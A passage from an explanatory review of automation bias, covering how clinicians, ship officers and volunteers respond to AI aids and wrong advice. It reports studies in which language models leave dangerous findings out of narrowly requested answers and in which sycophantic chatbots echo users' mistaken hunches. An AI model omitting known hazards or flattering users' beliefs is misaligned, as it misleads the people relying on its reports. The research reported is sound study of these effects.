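where s is the share of anomalies that the aid flags and u is the share of unflagged anomalies that the operator finds. Here the total can't fall below 80% even if she stops searching altogether, so it will always look better than her unaided 70%. To discover the loss, somebody has to measure u separately.

That is difficult because someone first has to find out which unflagged cases contained anomalies. Those cases may also be harder than average, as the invisible cancers in Alberdi's study were, so a low u does not prove that the operator has become careless. Alberdi and colleagues could estimate the software's effect only because a second group read the same cases without it.

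The total found can also fall if the operator is better than the aid. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) compared three radiologists' readings of 758 mammograms with and without AI. Half of the women had cancer. The radiologists worked in pairs and discussed any suspicious case. They found 81% of the cancers without the AI and 75% with it, while the AI alone flagged 69%. They found 16 additional cancers with its help but missed 39 that they had found without it.

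In their individual readings, the radiologists changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear after seeing the AI's output, and only six from clear to suspicious. Of the 168 changes, 111 were correct, and in the other 57 the radiologists dismissed a real cancer. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, so the AI also spared many healthy women a false alarm.

The developers had set the AI's threshold for ordinary screening, in which an unflagged woman very rarely has cancer. In this set, about a quarter of the unflagged women did. The radiologists did not know what proportion of the women had cancer, and they gave the missing flags too much weight. In an ordinary clinic, a missing flag might have been a good reason to change their minds.

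Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports on a prospective study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to about that of breast specialists. This benefits patients, but a higher overall detection rate doesn't show how well the radiologists did on the cancers that the AI failed to flag.

The hidden loss matters most for a new kind of anomaly that the aid cannot detect. If the operator's catch rate on unflagged cases has dropped from 70% to 30%, she finds only 30% of these new anomalies. If they make up a share n of all anomalies, the overall detection rate is 86% − 56% × n, which stays above 70% until n reaches about 29%. Below that level, the organisation's overall detection rate is still higher than it was without the aid, although the operator misses more than twice as many of the new anomalies as she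 would alone. If the aid stops working, every anomaly goes unflagged, and the lower catch rate applies to all of them.

### Hazards left out of an AI's answer

Some AI systems omit hazards that they are able to report. Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding, such as free air under the diaphragm. When Shin asked four language models for all clinically significant findings, they reported the dangerous finding almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

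None of the four models mentioned the danger when Shin told them to report only the nodule, but that was an explicit order. The request for a work-up is more troubling because a doctor could easily make it without meaning to exclude anything. Shin answers the objection that the models were just following instructions by saying that people who overlook the gorilla have also been told to look for something else. The comparison applies only to behaviour, because the models were given the finding in plain text and nothing in the experiment suggests that they failed to take it in, the way a person might.

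The same thing happened with images. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto chest images and asked the models to count the rib pairs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything in the image.

These four are no longer the strongest models, and results varied widely among all seven that Shin tested. One flagship model usually reported the hazards even when the request was narrow. Size alone did not help, since GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version. In a further test with 24 cases, a separate AI told to look for anything important recovered every finding that the first had omitted.

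Shin did not test how people respond to such answers. But a doctor who receives a thorough and accurate page about a nodule could easily mistake it for a complete reading of the scan. If she then searches the scan less carefully, as Taib's readers seem to have done, she may also miss what the AI left out. The AI would still get a perfect score on an evaluation that only checks what it wrote about nodules.

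### The cues on the *Royal Majesty*

After the *Royal Majesty* lost its satellite signal, its displays showed the ship within 200 metres of its planned route while it drifted 17 miles off course. The officers had several chances to notice the error on the last evening, and the NTSB's report includes their accounts of how they responded to each one.

The most direct cue was on the second navigation receiver, which used radio signals from land. The chief officer and the second officer both regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed, and the second officer did not use it to check the GPS. A backup used this way helps only if something else reveals the failure first. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, the positions should have differed by about 14 miles at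 17:00, so it is hard to see how he got that result. Even a mile was more than usual, since the navigator said the two positions normally agreed to within about 500 metres near the American coast.

The next cue was a buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw an object on the radar, seven miles ahead and to the left, and concluded that it was the buoy. It had appeared at the time, bearing and distance he expected, and it coincided with the buoy's plotted position on the radar display. This was a sensible check, because an unrelated object would seldom appear in exactly the right place. But his expectation came from the GPS, so the match showed only that there was an object where the GPS had led him to expect one. When the ship passed the object at about 19:20, the glare of the setting sun kept him from seeing what it was.

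The master telephoned ten minutes later to ask about the buoy. The chief officer replied that the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He did not mention that he had been unable to see it, and the master did not ask. He also did not tell the second officer, who took over at 20:00, so neither the master nor the second officer knew that the identification was uncertain.

The second officer soon reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, so he saw less of the ship's surroundings. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light to the left of the ship, and the reports of high red lights came soon after. The second officer acted on neither. At that time the autopilot's display showed the ship where he expected it to be, halfway between the first two buoys of the traffic lane. He later falsely told the master that he had seen the second of these buoys.

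The master was paying attention. Between 16:45 and 22:00 he telephoned the bridge three times and visited it three times. On his visits he looked at the chart, where the officers had plotted positions from the GPS, and at the map on the radar display, which used the same faulty position. Shortly after the lookouts reported the lights, he came to the bridge and talked with the second officer for several minutes, but nobody told him about the lights. He came back at about 22:00, checked the chart and the display again, and asked once more about the buoy, 25 minutes before the ship ran aground.

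## Do people take on an AI's errors through repeated use?

A single fault misled the officers of the *Royal Majesty* for a day and a half. An aid used for months could do slower damage if its users pick up its errors as habits. A radiologist whose software repeatedly and wrongly dismisses a certain kind of shadow might learn to dismiss such shadows too, even when she reads scans without it. To detect this, researchers have to examine judgements people make unaided, either before they see the advice on a case or after the aid is removed. Several laboratory experiments have found the effect, but there is much less evidence from workplaces.

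### How a small bias can grow

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a bias from people to an AI and back to people. First, 50 volunteers looked at sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers. Finally, 50 new volunteers judged 300 sets of faces. For each set, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs.

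| Who judged the faces | Share of sets called "more sad" |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 50% |
| First volunteers | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New volunteers, before using the network | 49.9% |
| New volunteers, last 50 sets with the network | 61.4% |

The last figure includes only the answers people gave before they saw the network's answer for that set. They were not copying the network, so their own way of judging faces must have changed.

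The network exaggerated the bias because the volunteers' answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point tilt towards "sad", it reproduced the tilt exactly. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it called every set of faces sad. Random answers contain no information about the faces, so the network's best strategy is to answer "sad" every time, which matches 53% of them. Answering "sad" 53% of the time would match only about 50%. The volunteers were right 63% of the time, so the network's bias fell between these two results.

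Glickman and Sharot tested only one turn of the loop, because they did not train a second network on the new volunteers' answers. A rough calculation suggests that this turn doubled the original bias, since the network multiplied it by about five and the new volunteers took on about 40% of the network's bias on average. A network trained on accurate answers would not have multiplied the bias, and each turn would have left only about 40% of it. Over further turns, an error may therefore grow if the training labels are unreliable and fade if they are good. This assumes that people always absorb the same share of the bias and that developers train each new model only on judgements by users of the last one.

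### Human advisers and accurate aids

The bias did not grow in a chain made up only of people. Volunteers who studied the first group's answers called 54.8% of new sets sad, not significantly more than the first group had. A third group, who saw those volunteers' answers as advice, did not become more biased.

The human advisers were less biased than the network, and participants knew they were human, so Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels to separate the two influences. By the end, participants called 55.3% of sets sad when told the network's answers came from another person, and 54.6% when told the human answers came from an AI. Both the strength of the bias and the AI label contributed. The label had its largest effect on whether people changed an answer immediately. They did so in about a third of disagreements with a supposed AI, whether or not it was one, but in only 11% to 17% of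 disagreements with a supposed human.

The same kind of learning can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated the percentage of moving dots that were heading right. One algorithm overstated the answer by about 25 points, a second made equally large errors in random directions, and a third was always accurate. After people worked with the overstating algorithm, their estimates rose by about two points. After they worked with the accurate one, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. The random errors caused no significant drift in either direction, which suggests that people absorb consistent errors more easily than erratic ones.

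Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them most, although the overstating one had changed their judgements just as much. Their reports were unreliable, like the pilots' memories of the false fire warning. They may still have had good reason to learn from the overstating algorithm, since someone who trusts an AI can't easily tell which patterns in its output are mistakes.

Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion, which depicted financial managers as white men in 85% of its pictures. They asked people to pick the most likely financial manager from six photographs. People chose a white man 32% of the time before looking at the generated pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

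### After the aid has gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested what happens when people lose an AI's help. Volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, using a simple rule based on whether most cells were dark or light. Some of them also saw a simulated AI's suggested diagnosis for each picture. The suggestions were usually right, but always wrong when 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. Volunteers without the AI rarely misjudged those pictures.

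The table gives the error rates on those pictures in two experiments, each with almost 200 people.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, AI then alone | 35% with the AI | 18% alone |
| Experiment 2, alone throughout | 6% alone | 5% alone |
| Experiment 3, AI then alone | 37% with the AI | 33% alone |
| Experiment 3, alone then AI | 7% alone | 37% with the AI |

People who had used the AI kept making its error after they stopped using it. They also showed the same bias on pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled. In the second experiment, former users classified an average of 2.9 out of five such pictures in the direction of the AI's bias, compared with 2.2 for people who had always worked alone. Practising alone first did not protect people from picking up the error, as the last row shows.

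Vicente and Matute consider two explanations. People who had stopped examining the pictures may have needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Two results favour learning: the errors spread to unfamiliar pictures, and in the third experiment they did not fall significantly after the AI was gone. In that experiment, 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so many of them learned from it even though they knew it was fallible. Vicente and Matute (2026) report in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that warnings reduce the effect.

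The disease was fictional, so these volunteers had no medical experience of it. They may have suspected that the AI had information missing from their instructions, whereas a doctor can compare its advice with years of other cases. Some evidence suggests that medical training does not remove the problem. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which medical trainees repeated an AI's systematic error in later decisions made without the AI. They were also slightly more accurate on the kinds of case where the AI had been right, so they seem to have learned from its correct advice as well as its error.

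### Too many dengue cases

People may pick up a biased aid's pattern in their own judgement even when they distrust the aid. Von Felten and colleagues asked their 46 participants to diagnose a cold, influenza or dengue from ten common symptoms. Each participant diagnosed 60 cases with each of two aids. The researchers trained one aid on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. For the other, they removed 95% of the cold and influenza cases from the training data, so dengue dominated. Each aid gave correct advice on exactly half the cases shown.

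People using the dengue-heavy aid became poor at recognising its good advice. Their relative AI reliance averaged 0.12, compared with 0.55 among people using the balanced aid. But they were better at resisting bad advice, with a relative self-reliance of 0.75 compared with 0.58. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the systematic bias and stopped relying on the aid altogether.

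Even so, the dengue-heavy aid doubled the odds, compared with the balanced one, that people would choose dengue over a cold after seeing its advice. Over the 60 cases, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice on a case. People can reject a particular diagnosis and still come to think that dengue is common.

The aid's bias could combine with base rate neglect. The instructions told participants that colds were extremely common and dengue very rare in Europe. At first they chose dengue less often than colds, but they chose influenza about as often as colds, which suggests they were already giving too little weight to how common each disease was. The biased aid's repeated dengue diagnoses then made them rely on that information even less. With the balanced aid, guesses of both dengue and influenza fell over time, in line with the base rates.

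The researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, so that finding is exploratory. They acknowledge that anchoring could explain some of the pattern. Dengue was also over-represented in the cases shown with the dengue-heavy aid, so the difference between the aids may partly reflect the mix of patients.

### When a chatbot echoes a hunch

A chatbot can strengthen a mistake that started with the user. *Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to agree with what its user already seems to believe. If the user takes this agreement for an independent opinion, they treat their own hunch as extra evidence that they are right.

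*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested this with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence that fitted the rule.

Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers that rise by two" and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. If it had picked at random from all sets of even numbers, perhaps one set in 50 would rise by two, so this example would favour the participant's guess over the broader rule "even numbers" by a likelihood ratio of 50. But if the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it matched the guess, the participant would have seen it whichever rule was true, so the ratio is 1 and the example doesn't help distinguish the two rules. Batista and Griffiths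 prove that even a perfectly logical user who overlooks this selection will tend to grow more confident without getting closer to the truth.

The results from the experiment, which had 557 participants, fit this prediction. Of those who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which examples to give, 5.9% found the rule, and confidence rose by an average of 5 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who received random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by an average of 57 points. Since most people in both groups were wrong, a fall in confidence was appropriate. More people in the random group left without giving a final rating, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Every sequence from the default chatbot obeyed the rule, so it gave people no false information.

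*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) formally models a similar process. When the simulated chatbot replies sycophantically, it offers whatever information will most raise the user's belief in what they have just said. Over a long conversation, this can make the user nearly certain of something false, even though the chatbot is not trying to persuade them of anything in particular.

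A chatbot that agrees with its users' mistakes can also hinder practical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to repair faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one designed to support their misconceptions and one designed to correct them. With the correcting chatbot, students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot they closed 5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Only seven of the 24 noticed that one chatbot was more agreeable than the other. However, the researchers deliberately made the chatbots very different, and the correcting one had hints drawn from the solutions, so the difference in results does not measure the harm that an ordinary chatbot does.

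The largest of these experiments found that ordinary AI advice helped. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which offered 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. The chatbot also made people more confident, and on tasks with a correct answer it raised their accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

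A more sycophantic version of the chatbot reduced this convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts. In the number puzzle, the default chatbot tended to give examples that matched the user's guess, so users had little to learn from. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot also raised opposing arguments, and people converged more when it raised a larger share of them. An agreeable tone therefore seems less harmful than leaving out evidence that would prove the user wrong.

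### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for the loop on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Three language models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Across five topics, the models' biases also resembled those of human forecasts from before ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the first step of the loop, in which models learn human biases, but five topics is a very small sample.

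Spiro found no clear sign of the second step, in which people learn the biases back from the models. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the release with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few forecasters can have used the technology for long. These forecasters were more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

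Some signs of lasting influence come from medicine. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. A case study can't rule out other reasons for the change, and adopting a good model's criteria would be an improvement.

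Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite an observational study of colonoscopy in which doctors who had routinely used AI found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. This might reflect a loss of skill or attention rather than learning the AI's particular mistakes. To show that doctors had learned those mistakes, researchers would need to find that the doctors' unaided errors had come to resemble the AI's more than the errors of similar doctors who had never used it did.

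It is also unclear how long an inherited error lasts. Glickman and Sharot left that question open, and Vicente and Matute's volunteers made their unaided judgements in the same experiment as their aided ones. The effects of talking to an AI can last for months, at least when the conversation corrects a mistake. In a study that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed, people who had discussed their misconceptions about psychology with a chatbot still held fewer of them two months later than people who had discussed a neutral topic with it. In a workplace, an error might last longer because the user works with the same aid every day, or fade sooner because biopsies and other test results expose it.

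## How often do experts follow wrong advice from current AI?

In recent experiments, doctors and officer cadets made mistakes in about 4% to 80% of cases after an AI gave them bad advice. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted. The researchers planted most of the bad advice, and the newest language model they used dates from 2024, so the figures show how people respond to an AI's mistakes but don't measure how often today's strongest models make them.

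### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the experiment usually cited, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale whose categories rise from benign to probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

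| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes and reports that the very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years of experience. That group had only five people, so the 45.5% is a rough estimate.

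The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers overstates the harm of wrong advice, because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. If these readers would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by 40. Some readers would also have chosen a wrong category without the AI, so an incorrect rating does not always mean that the reader adopted the AI's category.

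In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) warns against applying these figures to real clinics. The AI was fictitious, and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. A system in clinical use would also be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and about 77% if only 5% were. But radiologists might catch a smaller share of a more reliable aid's errors, since the flight-simulator experiments suggest that people check reliable aids less. Dratsch's experiment therefore probably exaggerates how many bad ratings a real aid would cause, but it may not exaggerate how likely a reader is to follow wrong advice when it appears.

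The cases with wrong advice may also have been harder. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, avoided this problem by preparing two versions of each of 15 breast imaging cases, one with an accurate AI estimate of cancer risk and one with a misleading estimate. Twenty radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) each saw one randomly chosen version of every case.

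Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, in 77.3% of cases with an accurate estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. When the patient had cancer, they chose correctly in 23 of 25 decisions with an accurate estimate and 12 of 25 with one that was too low. Across all cases, residents in their last two years did about as well with a misleading estimate (89.3% correct) as with an accurate one (90.7%).

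These senior residents coped much better than Dratsch's most experienced radiologists, possibly because their task made errors easier to see. They read descriptions that ChatGPT-4 Turbo had written and two radiologists had checked, so they did not have to find anything on an image. The misleading estimates also differed from the accurate ones by at least 33 percentage points. Someone who knew what the described findings usually mean could recognise most of the misleading estimates as wrong.

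### Correct answers given up

Neither experiment recorded what each doctor thought before seeing the advice, so we can't tell how many of their decisions were negative consultations, in which a person gives up a correct judgement. We can for the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, because its 28 experts first judged every image without the AI. The researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. By that standard, 38 of the 560 estimates (7%) were negative consultations.

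Rosbach and colleagues note that this rate is close to the 6% to 11% that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found in other medical specialties. It understates the chance that an expert follows wrong advice, because the 560 judgements include those in which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, and neither can produce a negative consultation. If, for example, the expert had been right and the AI wrong in 112 of the judgements, the experts would have given up 34% of those correct answers.

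The cut-off also makes the count somewhat arbitrary. A move from 24% to 26% can count as a negative consultation, while a much larger move from 30% to 60% cannot. On the full scale, the experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points without the AI to about 12 with it, even though the AI was highly accurate on only about half the images.

The experts also seemed to tell good advice from bad. In Rosbach's statistical model, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's own and 0.30 when it was further away. But part of this difference could be an artefact. If an expert's first estimate was unusually poor, the second would probably have been better without help, and the improvement would look like a response to good advice.

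In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues bring together four experiments in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final one. They report 330 clinicians in total, but the samples they describe add up to 314. Of these, 274 judged short endoscopy videos, and the others read knee scans, spinal X-rays or electrical traces of the heart (ECGs). The AI was right in 70% to 80% of cases, and only the X-ray experiment used a real model.

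They measure automation bias as an odds ratio:

automation bias = [G ÷ (N − G)] ÷ [K ÷ (N − K)]

Here G is the number of correct first answers that clinicians gave up after wrong advice, K is the number they kept despite wrong advice, and N is the total number of decisions. When G and K are small compared with N, the result is close to G ÷ K. The pooled figure was 0.19, so clinicians gave up roughly one correct answer for every five they kept, or about one in six of the correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice. The figure was highest for ECGs, at 0.30.

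Campagner and colleagues see no significant sign of automation bias when the ratio is below or close to 1. That standard is lenient, since clinicians who gave up 40 of every 100 correct answers at risk would score only about 0.67. A low ratio shows that clinicians usually kept their correct answers, but wrong advice may still have done considerable damage.

The pooled figure mostly reflects endoscopy, which accounted for about 12,000 of the decisions. Clinicians in these experiments rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer about twice as often as they accepted it.

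### Cadets and the public

Outside medicine, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public sample was aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets were future officers and not yet experts, but they had military training and some teaching about AI.

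Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most trials they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers looked for automation bias only in the easier trials, where the picture showed enough for participants to check the advice.

The public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 9.0% of these trials, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. These trials include ones in which the AI was right. In a statistical model of only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

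Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' education made them better judges of when to trust AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did and were more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. They also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still being tested, while the public switched almost equally often in both cases.

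The cadets were also much better at the task. In five untimed practice trials, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are nearly guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to the AI's. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five trials measure skill only crudely.

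The groups were also tested at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The researchers argue that this matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That answers the concern about skill, but three years of public discussion about AI's mistakes could still have made people more cautious about its advice.

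### Would wrong advice from a person do the same harm?

An expert who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI might have followed the same recommendation from anyone. This objection was raised about *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial for which Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

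The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which version each physician had received scored the answers, including the evidence given for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

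Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The adjusted difference in the accuracy of their preferred diagnosis was 18.3 points. These are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the other three made no difference, physicians lost an average of about 28 points on the overall score in each flawed case.

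Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so the trial shows that bad advice is harmful but not that physicians defer to AI in particular. The objection holds for this design, since every physician in the trial received recommendations from the same model.

A control group that received the same flawed recommendations under a human specialist's name would show whether the problem is specific to AI. Ideally, another group would receive the error-free version under that name. If the errors lowered scores equally under both labels, the problem would be with advice in general. If they lowered scores more under the AI's name, physicians would be giving the AI's advice more weight than a specialist's. A group with no recommendations would show how much of the 14 points was harm from the errors and how much was the lost benefit of good advice.

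The limited evidence on trained people mostly favours the objection. Labelling advice as coming from an AI or a human made little difference to the doctors in Gaube's experiment. In the aircraft experiment, Kahn and colleagues found that neither the cadets nor the matched public sample changed their answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, although that comparison combines right and wrong advice.

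*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) suggests the opposite. The researchers asked 295 people whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated. Participants received guidance that they were told came from either people or an AI, and it was right only half the time. Among those given AI guidance, people who felt more positive about AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones, while trust in other humans showed no such link among those given human guidance. The researchers conclude that AI may be uniquely placed to bias people. But their result compares people within each group, so it does not show that AI guidance did more harm on average than human guidance. The participants were also not experts.

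Even if the objection is right, a hospital that introduces an AI still adds a source of wrong advice that its doctors will sometimes follow. Whether it is right matters more for choosing a remedy, because teaching doctors about the weaknesses of language models would not correct a general readiness to accept advice. Qazi's trial does not show whether such teaching helps, because it had no untrained group.

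### One experiment, several percentages

In the aircraft experiment, the 9.0% figure for the public sample comes from 143 switches to the AI's wrong answer in 1,592 trials. The AI was wrong in only about half of those trials, and the rate among that half is about 18%.

Some participants had chosen the wrong answer before the AI suggested it, so they had no correct answer to give up. If 52% of the public's first answers were correct, as in the practice trials, then people abandoned about 35% of their correct answers when the AI suggested a wrong one. The same calculation for the cadets gives about 11%. Both estimates are rough because the practice trials had no time limit.

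The counting also affects the report's figure for rejecting correct advice, which was about 45% of trials in both groups. Each of the 702 members of the public had five easier trials, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI. That would give about 1,560 AI trials, close to the 1,592 that the researchers analysed, so the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. Someone who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected its advice.

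The other experiments differ just as much in what they count.

| Experiment | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Incorrect ratings, out of cases with wrong advice | 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Incorrect next steps by junior residents, out of cases with wrong advice | 55% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Correct answers given up, out of all judgements with AI | 7% |
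| Campagner and colleagues | Correct answers given up compared with correct answers kept | Odds ratio of 0.19 |
| Qazi and colleagues | Fall in average score when half the cases had errors | 14 points |
| Kahn and colleagues | Switches to a wrong answer, out of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% of cadets' trials, 9.0% of the public's |

The tenfold gap in this table overstates any advantage pathologists have over radiologists in resisting wrong advice. Dratsch's figures include mistakes the radiologists would have made alone, and Rosbach's include many judgements in which a negative consultation was impossible.

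A common denominator would not make these rates fully comparable. Dratsch's radiologists had to choose the exact category, whereas Dusunceli Atman's team accepted either of the two highest categories for a cancer. Qazi's physicians could ignore the recommendations altogether, so a low rate of following might just mean that few of them looked. The clinicians in Campagner's four experiments gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it. How easily a person can check the advice also depends on whether it concerns a described finding or a blurred shadow.

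The closest measure of how often experts follow wrong advice is the share of correct first answers that people give up after receiving it. This share equals 1 minus relative self-reliance in Schemmer's scheme. Campagner's clinicians gave up about 17% of their correct first answers, and Kahn's cadets perhaps 11%. These two figures at least describe the same kind of event, but the difference between them could come entirely from the tasks.

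### Experience, time pressure and confidence

Comparisons within an experiment are safer, because everyone does the same task and the researchers count errors the same way. These comparisons show fairly consistently that experience helps. After wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones. When the AI's category was too high, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with false aneurysm alerts.

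Experience might help people resist wrong advice by making them suspicious of AI or by making them better at the task. The residents' confidence in the AI suggests the second explanation. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that, on a scale from 1 to 5, senior residents' median confidence was 1 for misleading estimates and 5 for accurate ones, compared with 3 and 4 for junior residents. The seniors trusted the accurate estimates more than the juniors did, so they did not distrust the AI in general.

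In the pathology experiment, more experienced participants relied less on the AI overall. Rosbach and colleagues used a measure much like the weight of advice and found that reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of professional experience, so the most experienced group scored about 0.18 lower than the least experienced. They point out that lower reliance could also make experts neglect accurate advice.

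To create time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathologists ten seconds per image for half of the images. Average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. There were 19 negative consultations in each half. Those under time pressure ended up further from the truth, by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but with so few cases and such varied errors, the difference could easily be due to chance. A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a heavy caseload, because a busy pathologist can still spend longer on a difficult slide.

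The effect of confidence depends on when people report it. Pathologists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI later, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. In the knee-scan experiment that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists with low average confidence changed about 10% of their answers after seeing the AI's, and more confident ones changed 5%.

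Experts rely more on AI advice when they report higher confidence after seeing it. The pathologists in Rosbach's study rated their confidence at 3.64 on a five-point scale with the AI and 3.30 without it, and they relied on the AI more in the judgements they felt surest about. The AI may have made them feel sure, which led them to rely on it, or they may have felt sure because they had ended up agreeing with it.

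*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* offers some evidence on how this happens. Radiology residents rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and explained any changes. Those who changed a rating often said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which suggests that they had looked at the image again. When residents changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A supervisor reading a more confident report cannot tell whether the resident found new evidence or was just reassured by the AI.

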